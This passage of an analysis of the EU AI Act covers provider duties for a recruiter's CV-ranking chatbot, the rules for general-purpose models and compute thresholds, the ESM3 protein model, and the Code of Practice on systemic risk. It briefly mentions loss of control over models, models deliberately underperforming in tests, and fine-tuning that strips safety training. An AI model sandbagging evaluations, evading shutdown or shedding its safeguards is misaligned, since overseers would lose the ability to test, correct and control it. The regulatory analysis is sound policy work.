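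The comparison with bomb-making instructions is only partly convincing. Almost nobody has a good reason to ask for those, so refusing turns away few legitimate users. A chatbot that refused to compare CVs would also turn away an applicant choosing between two versions of their own, a use the Commission treats as harmless. A recruiter could get round the refusal by describing the candidates in other words.

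BSA and its critic both read more into paragraph 12 than it contains. The paragraph covers what suppliers write and how they present their products. It does not require them to block anything, so a supplier could comply with consistent documents alone.

### Four versions of the recruiter's request

In the simplest case, a software company builds a hiring product on another company's model. The software company is the provider because it supplies a system for a listed use under its own name, and its sales page is enough to prove the purpose. It has usually created a new system, since the European Commission explains that a model is not an AI system until someone adds components such as a user interface. If the company adapts a finished assistant instead, it becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c) by changing the assistant's purpose.

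The software company knows its own instructions to the model and its test results, but the model's developer knows how the model was trained and where it tends to fail. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. General-purpose model developers have separate duties to document their models. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from the agreement requirement, but developers of free and open-source general-purpose models are not. A company that downloads a free model for its hiring product therefore needs a written agreement with a developer it may never have contacted.

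Schnurr shows how quickly such chains grow. A company that rents a model through a cloud service may have a contract with the cloud firm but none with the model's developer. Microsoft's Copilot assistant uses OpenAI's GPT, so Microsoft may not have full information about the model.

BSA fears that this chain could also impose high-risk duties on makers of harmless components because of how another company uses them. In the Commission's examples, a program that sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database is exempt. If someone connects it to a model that ranks the candidates, the draft treats the combination as one high-risk system, so that suppliers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts. The Commission could remove the doubt with one sentence, but the concern seems overstated because the draft classifies the combination without naming the component's maker as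 its provider.

If the supplier of a general chatbot recommends it for shortlisting candidates, the supplier is the provider and the recruiter's firm is a deployer, with lighter duties such as following the instructions and supervising the system. The supplier's web pages, demonstrations and customer stories are evidence of this recommendation, because the definition of intended purpose treats sales material the same as instructions. DLA Piper notes that many suppliers explicitly mention human resources and recruitment in their marketing, and doubts that an exclusion in the terms of service would protect them.

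The word "recruitment" in an advertisement does not settle the matter, though, because it could refer to scheduling interviews or sending acknowledgements, both of which the Commission would exempt. An authority would have to find out which task the supplier was promoting. If the task is ranking, the supplier has most of the knowledge its duties require because it can test its own system, but it still lacks information about the firm's vacancies and applicants.

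The outcome is least certain when the supplier presents its chatbot as an assistant for everything and its terms do not mention hiring. On the Commission's draft reading, the supplier is the provider, while on BSA's reading, the recruiter's firm is. Both readings are based on the same documents, and the dispute is about what the failure to mention hiring means.

If the draft reading prevails, the supplier becomes responsible for far more than hiring, because it has also not ruled out uses such as exam marking and asylum decisions. It would have to show that its data and accuracy were suitable for every listed use, with almost no technical standards to follow. Few suppliers would attempt this when they could exclude these uses in their documents instead. In practice, paragraph 12 may therefore mainly lead more suppliers to forbid high-risk uses.

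If the supplier's terms forbid using the chatbot for hiring, and its other materials are consistent with the ban, the chatbot is not high-risk when it leaves the supplier. On Schnurr's reading, the recruiter's firm becomes the provider, and it has probably also broken its contract. The supplier's documents show what the chatbot was for, and the recruiter's conversations with it show what the firm did. But the supplier holds nearly all the technical information the firm would need as provider.

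### Whether a supplier can disclaim its duties

*How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that some suppliers were already excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies, the rules on what customers may do with a service. In the copy on LexisNexis, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the suppliers concerned that allowing such uses would make their systems high-risk by default.

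The argument that a ban works is that high-risk status depends on the intended purpose, which the supplier's documents define. A supplier that consistently rules out hiring therefore does not supply a hiring system, and a customer who uses the product to rank applicants anyway is responsible for that use.

A seller who labels a dangerous toy as a collector's item exploits the same weakness, but an inspector can usually see from the toy itself that it is meant for children. Examining a chatbot doesn't reveal whether its supplier intends it for hiring, because it will rank CVs as readily as it will write poems. The inspector has to rely on documents that the supplier controls.

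The rule on foreseeable misuse does not answer the argument. Only providers of high-risk systems have to plan for misuse, and the ban keeps the supplier out of that group, even though ranking applicants is about as foreseeable as any misuse of an office assistant.

Article 25(2) offers more, because it requires the original supplier to cooperate with a customer that becomes a provider. In July 2026 lawmakers specified what this cooperation includes. Under the current wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the supplier must, where relevant, hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This is roughly what the recruiter's firm would need.

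However, the supplier owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The 2024 wording, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*, mentioned only documentation in this exemption, which left some room to argue that the supplier still had to help in other ways. The amended wording closes that argument by also exempting the supplier from the duty to cooperate. Lawmakers thus improved matters for customers whose suppliers permit high-risk use and confirmed that other customers are owed no help.

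Contracts are unlikely to fill the gap. Article 25(4) contains no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk use, so a customer could claim that the supplier must still sign an agreement. A court would probably reject this claim because it would undo the exception in Article 25(2). The supplier could also close the customer's account. If a supplier permits the use, a firm of 60 people will normally have to accept the supplier's standard terms. The AI Office may publish model terms for such agreements, but using them is voluntary.

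Schnurr warns against pushing suppliers much harder. If suppliers find duties to share information uncertain or excessive, they may refuse to supply companies in high-risk fields at all, including medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. Microsoft and other companies supported the series in which the paper appeared, but the risk is real, as suppliers' bans on high-risk use show.

Under the draft guidelines, a supplier's ban on a use is ineffective if the supplier promotes that use elsewhere. The guidelines are less helpful about a supplier that publishes a consistent ban, learns that customers ignore it, and does nothing. The Commission could say in the final version that knowingly tolerating a use over a long period is evidence of intending it. This would stretch Article 3(12), which refers to information the provider supplies, but less than relying on what is feasible and foreseeable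 would.

### Placing the burden on whoever picks the use

The best defence of the present rule is that it is fair. The recruiter's firm used the tool to rank people even though the supplier had told it not to. The firm knows the job and the applicants, and it can read the CVs itself. The supplier cannot see most of this, and it would be strange to make suppliers assess their products for every purpose a customer might choose against their instructions. BSA adds that one clearly identified provider is better for regulators and users than responsibility split along a supply chain.

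This argument is persuasive about blame but much less so about the work, which includes examining the training data, documenting the system's design and testing its accuracy. A firm hiring a bookkeeper has no access to the data and probably nobody who could judge it. It could run a small test, for example by changing the names on some CVs to see whether the ranking changes. But the supplier may update the chatbot the following week, and the firm would then have to repeat the test. A supplier could run such tests once for thousands of customers.

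The firm's realistic options are therefore to stop using the assistant to screen applicants or to buy a product from a company that has accepted the provider's duties. That may be a good result. Article 25(1)(c) would then work mainly as a deterrent, making the casual ranking of applicants too burdensome for a firm that has thought about the law.

Penalties deter misuse only if someone might detect it. The recruiter may be using a personal account without the employer's knowledge, and Bertuzzi sees a significant risk for companies that do not keep track of how their staff use AI. Rejected applicants will rarely learn that a chatbot ranked them. The supplier is in the best position to notice this use across its customers, but under the current rules it faces the least legal risk if it forbids the use and does not check for it.

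## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The recruiter's chatbot is hard to classify because the AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a system is for. Chapter V of the Act avoids that question by regulating the general-purpose model inside the chatbot instead of the chatbot. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the rules for systems depend on the context of use, whereas the rules for models apply however the models are used. Lawmakers took more than two years to reach this approach, after first trying one closer to product law.

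### From the Council's text to the December 2023 deal

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not mention general-purpose AI (Lee and Chaudhry, *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*). The Council's text of December 2022 tried to fit general-purpose systems into the existing design by defining them as systems that their providers intended to perform generally applicable functions, such as translation or answering questions. This made generality one more kind of intended purpose. If people could use such a system for a high-risk task, its provider would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them, and assess its own conformity.

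Providers could avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. But the exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people would misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse also had to take steps to stop it. This exemption was narrower than the one in the final Act, under which a supplier can ban the use of its chatbot for hiring and then ignore customers who break the ban.

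Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. It put duties on the developers of "foundation models", however the models were used. Before release, a developer would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, document the model, and register it in an EU database. Gstrein and colleagues cite a parliamentary adviser, Kai Zenner, who explained that Parliament wanted to deal with the whole supply chain so that developers could correct problems such as language bias before hundreds of other companies had built on the model.

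France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn, arguing in a joint paper that the Act should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology, and that codes of conduct would be enough for foundation models. France and Germany also had young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that hoped to compete with American developers. The three governments' proposal was consistent with the rest of the Act, which regulates uses, but it would have left the buyers of a model to cope with flaws that only its developer could examine properly.

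The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session. Under the deal, every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it and respect copyright, but only providers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce risks. Parliament got binding duties on models, while the governments got a much shorter list of duties for most companies and a code of practice to fill in the details.

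### Duties for every model

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. Its provider has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces in their current wording:

1. Keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and give it to the authorities on request.
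2. Give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining.
4. Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using a template from the Commission's AI Office.

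Article 54 adds that a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. The reasoning is that anyone can inspect a model whose weights and architecture are public. The copyright duties remain, because published weights do not reveal what the developer trained the model on. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret "open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with very many users to seek separate permission. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek such permission.

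The four duties in Article 53 all concern information or copyright. None requires a model to be accurate, unbiased or safe, so a provider can comply while supplying a poor model if it documents the model properly. Only the rules on systemic risk go further.

### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

Under the Act, a risk is systemic only if it is "specific" to a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through its effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights.

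A model with high-impact capabilities counts as having systemic risk. Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications) to train it. In early 2025 the Commission estimated that training on this scale cost tens of millions of euros.

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers allocate computing power before they start training, so many have to notify before the model exists. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, for example because it is much less capable than the most capable models. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.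 The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the danger, which is reasonable because machinery law also covers chainsaws with good blade guards.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size of the training data, the types of input and output, and the number of users. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider.

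Article 55 adds duties that product engineers would recognise. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its servers against theft and tampering. The Code of Practice sets out how to meet these duties.

Compute is an attractive measure because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it against hardware records, but it is also crude. Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the American think tank the Aspen Institute, objects that better data and algorithms improve models without more compute, and that developers may optimise their models to stay below the threshold. The guidelines leave some room for this. For example, a developer who trains a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation,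 does not have to count the compute that went into the large one.

A second difficulty is that the Act measures risk relative to the most advanced models. Epoch AI, a research group, had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ floating-point operations by June 2025, and the European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the Act as amended in July 2026, still gives that figure as the threshold. The Commission must raise the threshold if necessary to reflect the state of the art. But a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 will be just as capable of it in 2029, even if ten newer models have overtaken it. Society may have better defences by then, which would be a good reason to relax the rules, but a rise in the average model's compute is not a good reason.

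### What the chapter kept from product law

The drafters of Chapter V kept some of the inherited tools and dropped the ones most closely connected with inspecting a product before sale.

| Tool of product law | In the rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Provider as the responsible party | Kept |
| Placing on the market as the trigger | Kept, with some duties starting earlier |
| Technical documentation | Kept |
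| Representative in the EU | Kept |
| Presumption of conformity through harmonised standards | Kept, but no standards exist |
| Recall from the market | Kept, as a power of the Commission |
| Intended purpose as the test of which rules apply | Dropped |
| Conformity assessment and notified bodies | Dropped |
| Declaration of conformity and CE mark | Dropped |
| Surveillance by national authorities | Replaced by the Commission's AI Office |

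The Act keeps some concepts from product safety law but changes their meaning. A toy reaches the market when someone supplies it to a shop or a buyer. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if people can reach it through a website, an app or a cloud service. It also includes a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. Without this broader meaning, a company could avoid the rules by keeping its model on its own servers and selling only the results.

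Providers cannot yet use the presumption of conformity because there are no standards for models. Following the Code of Practice does not give them the presumption, and the Commission describes the Code as a temporary tool until standards are ready.

Intended purpose also still has a role. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the documentation for companies that build on a model must cover the tasks it is intended to perform and the provider's acceptable use policy. However, intended purpose no longer affects which rules apply to the model, so a provider cannot avoid the duties in Article 53 by declaring that its language model is only for writing poems.

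The absence of conformity assessment matters most for the powerful models. A provider has to tell the Commission that it is training one but does not have to wait for approval, and no outside body has to certify the model before release. Dropping the assessment was sensible in 2023, because nobody had yet written requirements clear enough to assess general-purpose models against. The negotiators could instead have required authorisation, as EU law does for medicines, but no public authority then had the staff to examine such a model.

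Centralising enforcement also made sense because a handful of companies supply the same models to every member state, and 27 national authorities would have had to compete for the few people able to examine them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Which models count

"Significant generality" is too vague for a small developer to apply, so the Commission set an indicative criterion in its guidelines of July 2025. Under this criterion, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, as text or speech, or produce images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

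The consultation draft had set the threshold at 10²², according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that some of the models used to set the lower figure were university and non-profit research projects, which it did not consider representative of the models that should be in scope.

The figure comes from a passage in the Act's preamble under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission estimated the compute of eight models of roughly that size at between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³. In these estimates, size and compute are only loosely connected. One language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, while another with 600 million is above it because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

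For most language models the estimate takes one line:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, on which the model is trained. The factor is 6 because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to correct the model afterwards.

Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 63 times the threshold for general-purpose models and 63% of the threshold for systemic risk. With 24 trillion tokens, the total would be just over 10²⁵, and the company would have to notify the European Commission. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith may in fact be over the systemic-risk threshold.

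The criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10²⁴ operations to train it, because it does only one task. Models for chess, weather forecasting or composing music are also excluded if they can do nothing else. A model that misses the criterion still counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

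### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies fine-tune someone else's model, which means training it further on their own data. In the guidelines, the Commission drew on the *Blue Guide*, its handbook on product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. For models, it replaced that judgement with a numerical threshold. Whoever modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

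The threshold for becoming a provider by modifying the 70-billion-parameter model is a third of its training compute, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. A hospital group that fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens of medical notes uses 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰, or 4.2 × 10²¹, operations. This is one five-hundredth of the threshold, so the group does not become the model's provider. It would have to use 5 trillion tokens to do so. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach the threshold. A modifier that did would have to document only its own changes and data, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case the modified model would also count as having systemic risk, and the modifier would take on the duties in Article 55.

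If the modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model without systemic risk drops to a third of 10²³ floating-point operations. A company modifying the same 70-billion-parameter model would then become a provider after training on about 80 billion tokens, instead of almost 5 trillion, because the developer had not disclosed the compute.

Compute is also a poor measure of what a modification does. In October 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke down the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. The Commission's underlying principle is that a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing safeguards could arguably qualify. But a company that relied on the published compute threshold would reasonably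 conclude that it had no duties. It would probably be better to expect the original provider to foresee such cheap changes when it assesses its model.

### ESM3, a model of proteins

ESM3 is a test of whether "general-purpose" covers the models that could do serious harm. The American company EvolutionaryScale released it in June 2024 to work with proteins, the chains of amino acids that carry out most functions in living cells. Its developers converted each protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and function into symbols, hid some of the symbols and trained the model to predict them, as Biohub's *ESM3* explains. A scientist can enter part of a protein, or keywords for what it should do, and the model designs the rest. The developers used ESM3 to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest one known in nature, after two rounds of laboratory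 tests with 96 candidates in each.

The same ability might help someone design a harmful protein. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They conclude that the model's provider should have to assess and mitigate the danger, but that the Act does not appear to meaningfully regulate the model.

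Their evidence of danger is suggestive at best. They worked from ESM3's documentation, ran no experiments and describe their ratings as subjective. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk, since an attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and skill. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, EvolutionaryScale removed data on viruses, and some proteins from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous agents, as a precaution before training the version anyone can download. That makes the open version less useful to an attacker, although someone with the right data and expertise could train it further.

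The legal argument depends on which version of ESM3 is at issue. Qureshi and colleagues concentrate on the open version, because an attacker could most easily get hold of it, and write that even this version, the smallest, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That figure is for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, so the Commission's formula gives about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations. EvolutionaryScale trained the open version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, for which the same formula gives about 2.5 × 10²¹.

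| | Open version | Largest version |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Free download | Online, with safety filters |
| Training compute | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 1.07 × 10²⁴ |
| Above 10²³ (general-purpose) | No | Yes |
| Generates language, or images or video from text | No | No |
| Above 10²⁵ (systemic risk) | No | No |

The open version is therefore at about one-fortieth of the first threshold, not ten times above it. ESM3 still falls outside the guidelines' criterion, and the open version does so for two reasons.

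### Where the gap lies

Qureshi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the Act, which does not define generality, and partly to the guidelines, which resolve that ambiguity against treating biological models as general-purpose. The Act's text can support either classification for ESM3. The model can predict protein structures, design new proteins and suggest what a protein does, and other software can build on its output, so it performs several distinct tasks. The open version also has more than the one billion parameters mentioned in the preamble. But all of these tasks concern proteins, and the preamble's typical examples are models that generate text, audio, images or video.

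The clearest sign that lawmakers had biology in mind is in Annex XIII, which lists "biological sequences" among the types of input and output to consider when designating a model as having systemic risk. The preamble also names lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk. Neither passage settles whether a specialised biology model counts as general-purpose, because both concern models that already do, and both would fit a language model that also reads DNA.

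The Commission's view seems to have narrowed. In its early 2025 answers, it accepted that a model could be general within a single modality, and that it could still be general if its developer had made it particularly good at tasks in one domain. By July, it had limited the criterion to language and to images or video made from text, on the grounds that no other modality confers as wide a range of abilities as language. It still allows exceptions, so it could treat the largest ESM3 as general-purpose without changing the guidelines.

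Removing the language condition, as Qureshi and colleagues suggest, would have an odd result. The largest ESM3 would meet the criterion, although its users reach it through an online service with safety filters. The open version, which worries Qureshi and colleagues more, would still fall short because it was trained with too little compute. The Commission would have to find that the open version was general despite its size, and then designate it as equivalent in capabilities or impact to the most advanced models. That equivalence is difficult to argue for the weaker of the two models.

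The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. A commercial drug-design tool would probably not qualify, but a model released for academic use might. Providers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and by then nobody could retrieve the copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded.

The guidelines are the main obstacle to designating the largest ESM3 model, and the Commission could revise them quickly. For small or specialised models, the main obstacle is the Act itself, because it recognises systemic risk only in general-purpose models. A model that only designed toxins would be more worrying than ESM3 but further from the definition. Qureshi and colleagues' most radical proposal is to amend the Act so that the Commission can designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose. They prefer to start by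 designating models under the present text and revising the guidelines, which would be quicker. They also suggest EU export controls on biological models, but these would not stop misuse inside the EU.

The high-risk rules do not cover ESM3 either, because protein design is not on the list of high-risk uses and ESM3 is not a safety component of a regulated product.

### A correction or a separate set of rules

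One reading of Chapter V is that lawmakers saw the flaw in the design they had inherited and corrected it. They stopped asking what a model was for and put duties on the company that knows most about it, starting before release and lasting as long as the model is in use. They also did without conformity assessment and the CE mark, so by late 2023 they could imagine rules outside product law. A software company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model now has a right to information that the 2021 proposal would not have given it.

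On the other reading, lawmakers added new rules without fixing the flaw. The high-risk chapter still depends on intended purpose, and the duties on models do little for the recruiter's firm with its 200 applications. The provider's documentation is for companies that build the model into a system, but the firm only uses a finished chatbot. The risk of unfair rejections may not count as systemic either, because a systemic risk must be "specific" to a model's high-impact capabilities and, as Aspen Digital notes, older and simpler software can discriminate too.

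The first reading is right about dangers that come from what a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack, because testing for them doesn't require knowing the user's purpose. The second is more accurate for harms that depend on the setting, such as a biased shortlist. ESM3 fits neither reading well, because its danger would come from its capabilities, but the drafters chose to examine capabilities only in models that are general.

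The Council's 2022 text would have connected the two sets of rules by requiring a supplier, such as the company that controls the chatbot, to act when it learned of high-risk misuse by another firm. The negotiators dropped that duty along with the rest of the Council's approach, and neither Chapter V nor the rules on changes of purpose contain a general replacement.

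## The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, without specifying how. A toymaker facing a similarly general requirement could look up a harmonised standard, but by October 2026 the Commission had requested none for general-purpose models. Most large providers instead rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025.

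The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright help all providers meet their duties under Article 53. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk and is the EU's main attempt to work out how a company can assess the risks of a product with no stated purpose.

### How the Commission got a code

In autumn 2024 the Commission appointed independent experts to chair the four working groups drafting the Code, rather than giving the job to CEN and CENELEC. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and three with safety. Nearly 1,000 people signed up to comment on the drafts. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs planned to draw on a survey and workshops with providers in the final round.

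The chairs finished the Code in nine months, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline but much faster than the standards bodies produced their first AI standard. They saved time partly by leaving many decisions to signatories, the companies that signed the Code. Signatories often have to do whatever is "appropriate" or "state of the art", and choose the tests and limits themselves.

The chairs also wrote the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* expecting only 5 to 15 providers to have these duties, according to their accompanying statement. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

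### Starting from the harm

A signatory first writes a framework describing how it will assess risks, how much risk it will accept and who is responsible. It must settle the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, and review it at least once a year. The closest equivalent in product law is a quality management system, which for some products must be audited and approved by a notified body before the maker can sell them. The framework does not need the AI Office's approval.

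The provider must also estimate in the framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. Lift makers do not have to forecast how dangerous their future lifts will be, because lifts do not become more dangerous as they improve.

The provider then identifies the risks. An engineer assessing a machine starts with its intended purpose. A model provider has no such starting point, so the Code begins with harms. Every signatory must assess four of them:

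1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes it much easier to build or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
2. Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
3. Cyber offence, where a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding security flaws automatically.
4. Harmful manipulation, where a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

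The provider must also look for other risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission gives discrimination and damage to privacy as examples. But the Act's narrow definition of systemic risk probably excludes most everyday cases, such as a recruiter's biased shortlist.

For each remaining risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. In one, a chemistry graduate with a rented laboratory might ask the model for help with a step that amateurs usually fail at. The scenario is a sensible replacement for much of what intended purpose provides in product law, because it gives the testers a user, a goal and a set of tools. However, a toymaker can finish testing a toy against its few foreseeable uses, while a list of a model's possible harms has no natural end, and a provider will not test for a harm that nobody at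 the company thought of.

### Testing the model

The provider collects evidence from outside the model, such as incident records and expert interviews, and tests the model itself. Some tests must be open-ended, to find unexpected behaviour. Testers must try at least as hard as the attackers in the scenario, for instance by giving the model extra tools, computing time or training. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most tests.

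Finally, the provider estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It may give percentages and sums of money, or a label such as "moderate". Two competent teams could label the same model differently without either making a mistake, whereas any laboratory that checks whether a toy fits inside the test cylinder will get the same answer.

Independent evaluators, who resemble notified bodies, must usually test the model as well. The provider may skip this testing if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. A notified body can keep a product off the market by refusing a certificate, but if an independent evaluator reports that a model is dangerous, the provider still decides whether to release it.

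### A limit that the provider sets

Under the Code, the provider sets its own limits, whereas regulators fixed the width of the toy cylinder for every toymaker. For each of the four named risks, the provider must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must then justify how these tiers keep the risk acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

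OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example of this. OpenAI has assessed its models under its own Preparedness Framework since December 2023. It rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

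Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, both far above GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. OpenAI still released the model on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra its first model at the Critical level and attributes the decision to release it to much stronger protections. These included stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved copies and monitoring of how it uses tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). At first, users could give Astra defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from writing attacks. OpenAI planned to give trusted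 users more access later.

This is more or less what the Code asks for. When the model reached a higher tier, the provider added safeguards, judged the remaining risk acceptable and released it. But "limit" is a little misleading, because reaching the tier changed the conditions of release without preventing it. In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI had promised to release only models that scored "Medium" or below once safeguards were in place. It dropped those scores in April 2025 and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The highest level was then "Critical", so OpenAI would have to define a higher one for Astra to satisfy the Code, unless it has already done so.

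### Safeguards, reports and responsible managers

Machinery law requires manufacturers to first design the danger out, then add guards, and rely on warnings only for what remains. The Code does not rank safeguards in this way. Its examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and initially giving access only to vetted users. The safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them.

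A provider must also protect its models from theft, a risk that toy safety rules do not have to address. Its defences should stop at least the equivalent of ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of €1 million. A provider can skip these measures if anyone can already download a more capable model, since a thief would then have little reason to steal the weaker one.

The provider records its tests, results and reasoning in a model report, which corresponds to a manufacturer's technical documentation. A toymaker keeps that documentation and shows it to inspectors when they ask. A signatory must send its report to the AI Office by the model's release, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. It must normally update the reports for its most capable models every six months. The Code is stricter here than the rules for most CE-marked products, because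 the regulator receives the evidence without having to ask for it.

The Code also divides responsibility for risk inside the company. Some people manage the risks, others support and monitor that work, others check it, and a committee of the board or a similar body oversees them all. One way to comply is to put a senior executive who does not also run research or products in charge of monitoring risk. Product laws rarely regulate a company's management in this much detail, although makers of medical devices must name a person responsible for compliance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares the arrangement with best practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a checklist for providers, because it found this part of the Code most in need of clarification.

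If something goes wrong, the provider must send a first report within a set time after learning that its model was involved:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

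The periods of 2, 10 and 15 days match those in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and before that in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. The Code adds the five-day period. A hospital usually knows which pump failed, but a company may never learn that a model helped someone break into its network. Signatories must therefore search sources such as police and media reports, and make it easy for others to report incidents to them.

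### What tests before release can miss

The tiers, the safeguards and the model report all depend on tests that show what a model can do. One difficulty is that when a model solves everything in a test, as Astra did on ExploitBench, the score doesn't show how much further its abilities go. Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym is more informative because that test included tasks it didn't solve.

Tests that models can still fail are becoming harder to build. METR, which independently evaluates AI models, reported a similar finding in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, it found that this horizon was doubling about every seven months. A team that spends half a year writing harder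 tasks may therefore find that models have nearly caught up. Timing human experts on longer tasks also costs more, and many of these tasks have no answer that a computer can check.

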